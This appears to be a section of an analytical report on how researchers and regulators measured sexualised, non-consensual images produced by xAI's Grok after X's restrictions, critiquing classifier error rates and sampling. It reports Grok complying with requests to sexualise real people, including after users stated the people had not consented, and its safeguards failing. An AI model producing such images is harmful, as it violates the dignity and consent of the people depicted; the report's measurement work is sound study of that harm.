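Part of the drop may also come from how researchers define a sexualised image. Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The women pictured may object to these too. A one-piece swimsuit counts as sexualised under CCDH's definition, but a model that checks for "minimal attire" could easily pass it.

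The restrictions covered only Grok's account on X. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual content, and AI Forensics found that most of the 2,000 conversations it examined there contained nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't describe the sample as random, so it can't show how common such images were among all private requests. The conversations still show that a falling rate on one service can leave the company's other services unchanged.

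### Counting requests as well as pictures

A picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to it. Engadget notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its estimate includes both edited photographs of real people and images of women whom Grok invented from a text description. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all three million images non-consensual. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks estimated roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, while CCDH's total corresponds to 190 sexualised images a minute. The two figures cover different dates and perhaps different parts of the stream, and only the Copyleaks figure is limited to non-consensual images.

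A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X's restrictions. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. The study used Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, to analyse each whole conversation, compare the pictures before and after, and classify whether the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied.

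The model answered yes to both questions for 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%. One of the researchers then reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. More than four in ten flags were wrong, even though the model flagged only about 2% of the conversations it should not have. The measured-rate formula predicts this pattern when the true rate is low. A 2% error rate would hardly have mattered in CCDH's sample, where most images counted as sexualised, but here it would have raised the estimate by nearly three quarters without the review.

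The review could correct false flags but not misses. To look for misses, three researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, and the model's recall on this sample was above 98%. Fontana and colleagues conclude that misses are probably limited. This is too optimistic, because unflagged conversations, the only ones that can contain misses, made up half of the sample but about 18 in 19 of the full set.

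The recall of 98.3% reflects one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations that were labelled. The full set had 47,398 unflagged conversations. If the model missed one in every 100 of those too, it missed about 470 cases, which would make the true rate about 4% instead of 3% and the model's recall about 76%. One case in 100 is weak evidence, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Labelling another 1,000 unflagged conversations would narrow this range considerably.

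Fontana and colleagues could not analyse 1,436 conversations because their images were no longer available. X may have removed some of these images for breaking its rules, so abusive pictures could be more common among the missing images than among those analysed.

Even with the full conversation, the researchers could not establish consent. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and excluding these cases leaves a rate of 2.94%. The wording is only a rough guide to consent, because a user can ask for a picture of a friend who has agreed, or pretend to be the person in a stranger's photograph. The three researchers also disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate or showed a real person. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.73, and only one of them made the final decisions.

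The gap between this 3% and CCDH's 65% doesn't show how well X's restrictions worked, because CCDH counted every picture of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required a request to sexualise a real person. They say they have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

### What users asked for

The conversations show that a nudity detector is poorly suited to catching this kind of abuse. A language model sorted the 1,526 confirmed cases by type of request and could assign several types to one case. About 60% involved making clothes more revealing, 54% involved a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or otherwise increasing nudity. Users asked Grok to open two shirt buttons, make a dress transparent or put someone in a bunny costume. NudeNet may find no exposed breasts or genitalia in such a picture, and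 its labels don't indicate whether the person chose to wear the costume.

Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the request, the original photograph and the edited picture together before Grok posts anything. Their model checked all three and still wrongly flagged many pictures, so a service that blocked every picture the model flagged would refuse many legitimate edits.

Most requests were also more direct than the prompts in many laboratory tests. Researchers who test concept erasure often use prompts designed to get past a safeguard. AI Forensics found that in December, Grok's users could simply ask for a woman in a bikini. If a service accepts direct requests, its generator's failure rate on adversarial prompts is a poor measure of how often ordinary users will cause harm.

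The confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 people, nine of whom made about a fifth of the requests. Without those nine people's cases, the rate would fall from about 3.1% to 2.4%. A service could therefore reduce the number of abusive pictures by suspending a few accounts, without improving its classifier. A test with a fixed list of prompts would not show the reduction.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. In a sample, the model agreed with human annotators on this label 99.5% of the time. The finding that 23% were private individuals is much less reliable, because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time and often confused private individuals with content creators. Fontana and colleagues consider 23% conservative because some people in other categories may also be private, but the model could just as well have labeled people who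 belong in those categories as private.

### How regulators used the evidence

Most of the official investigations began before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. AI Forensics' timeline lists a French investigation on 2 January, a British one on 12 January and a Californian one on 14 January, so that estimate can't have prompted them, although earlier reports and smaller counts may have. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026), the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". In the United States, The New York Times' article became part of the record of a House hearing in February.

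Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British regulator's page about its case, refers to "widespread reports" and to information that Ofcom gathered with its legal powers, but cites none of the outside estimates. This is reasonable, because Ofcom has to decide whether X met its duties on illegal content, and the share of pictures that show people in revealing clothing doesn't establish that. As of 14 October 2026, the case was still open and Ofcom had not issued provisional findings.

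Reports of abuse continued in the meantime. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a WIRED analysis that found explicit pictures on Grok's image service. xAI then removed the links. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users told it the people in them had not consented. These findings show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users.

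Outside researchers also can't measure how well xAI's filters work from the pictures Grok posts, because they don't know how many requests the filters blocked. Fontana and colleagues applied for research access to X's data under European law, and X refused. They then collected public posts through ten accounts of their own, which probably broke X's rules. Ofcom can legally require X to hand over information, so it could ask for the number of blocked requests and a sample of them, along with any classifier scores.
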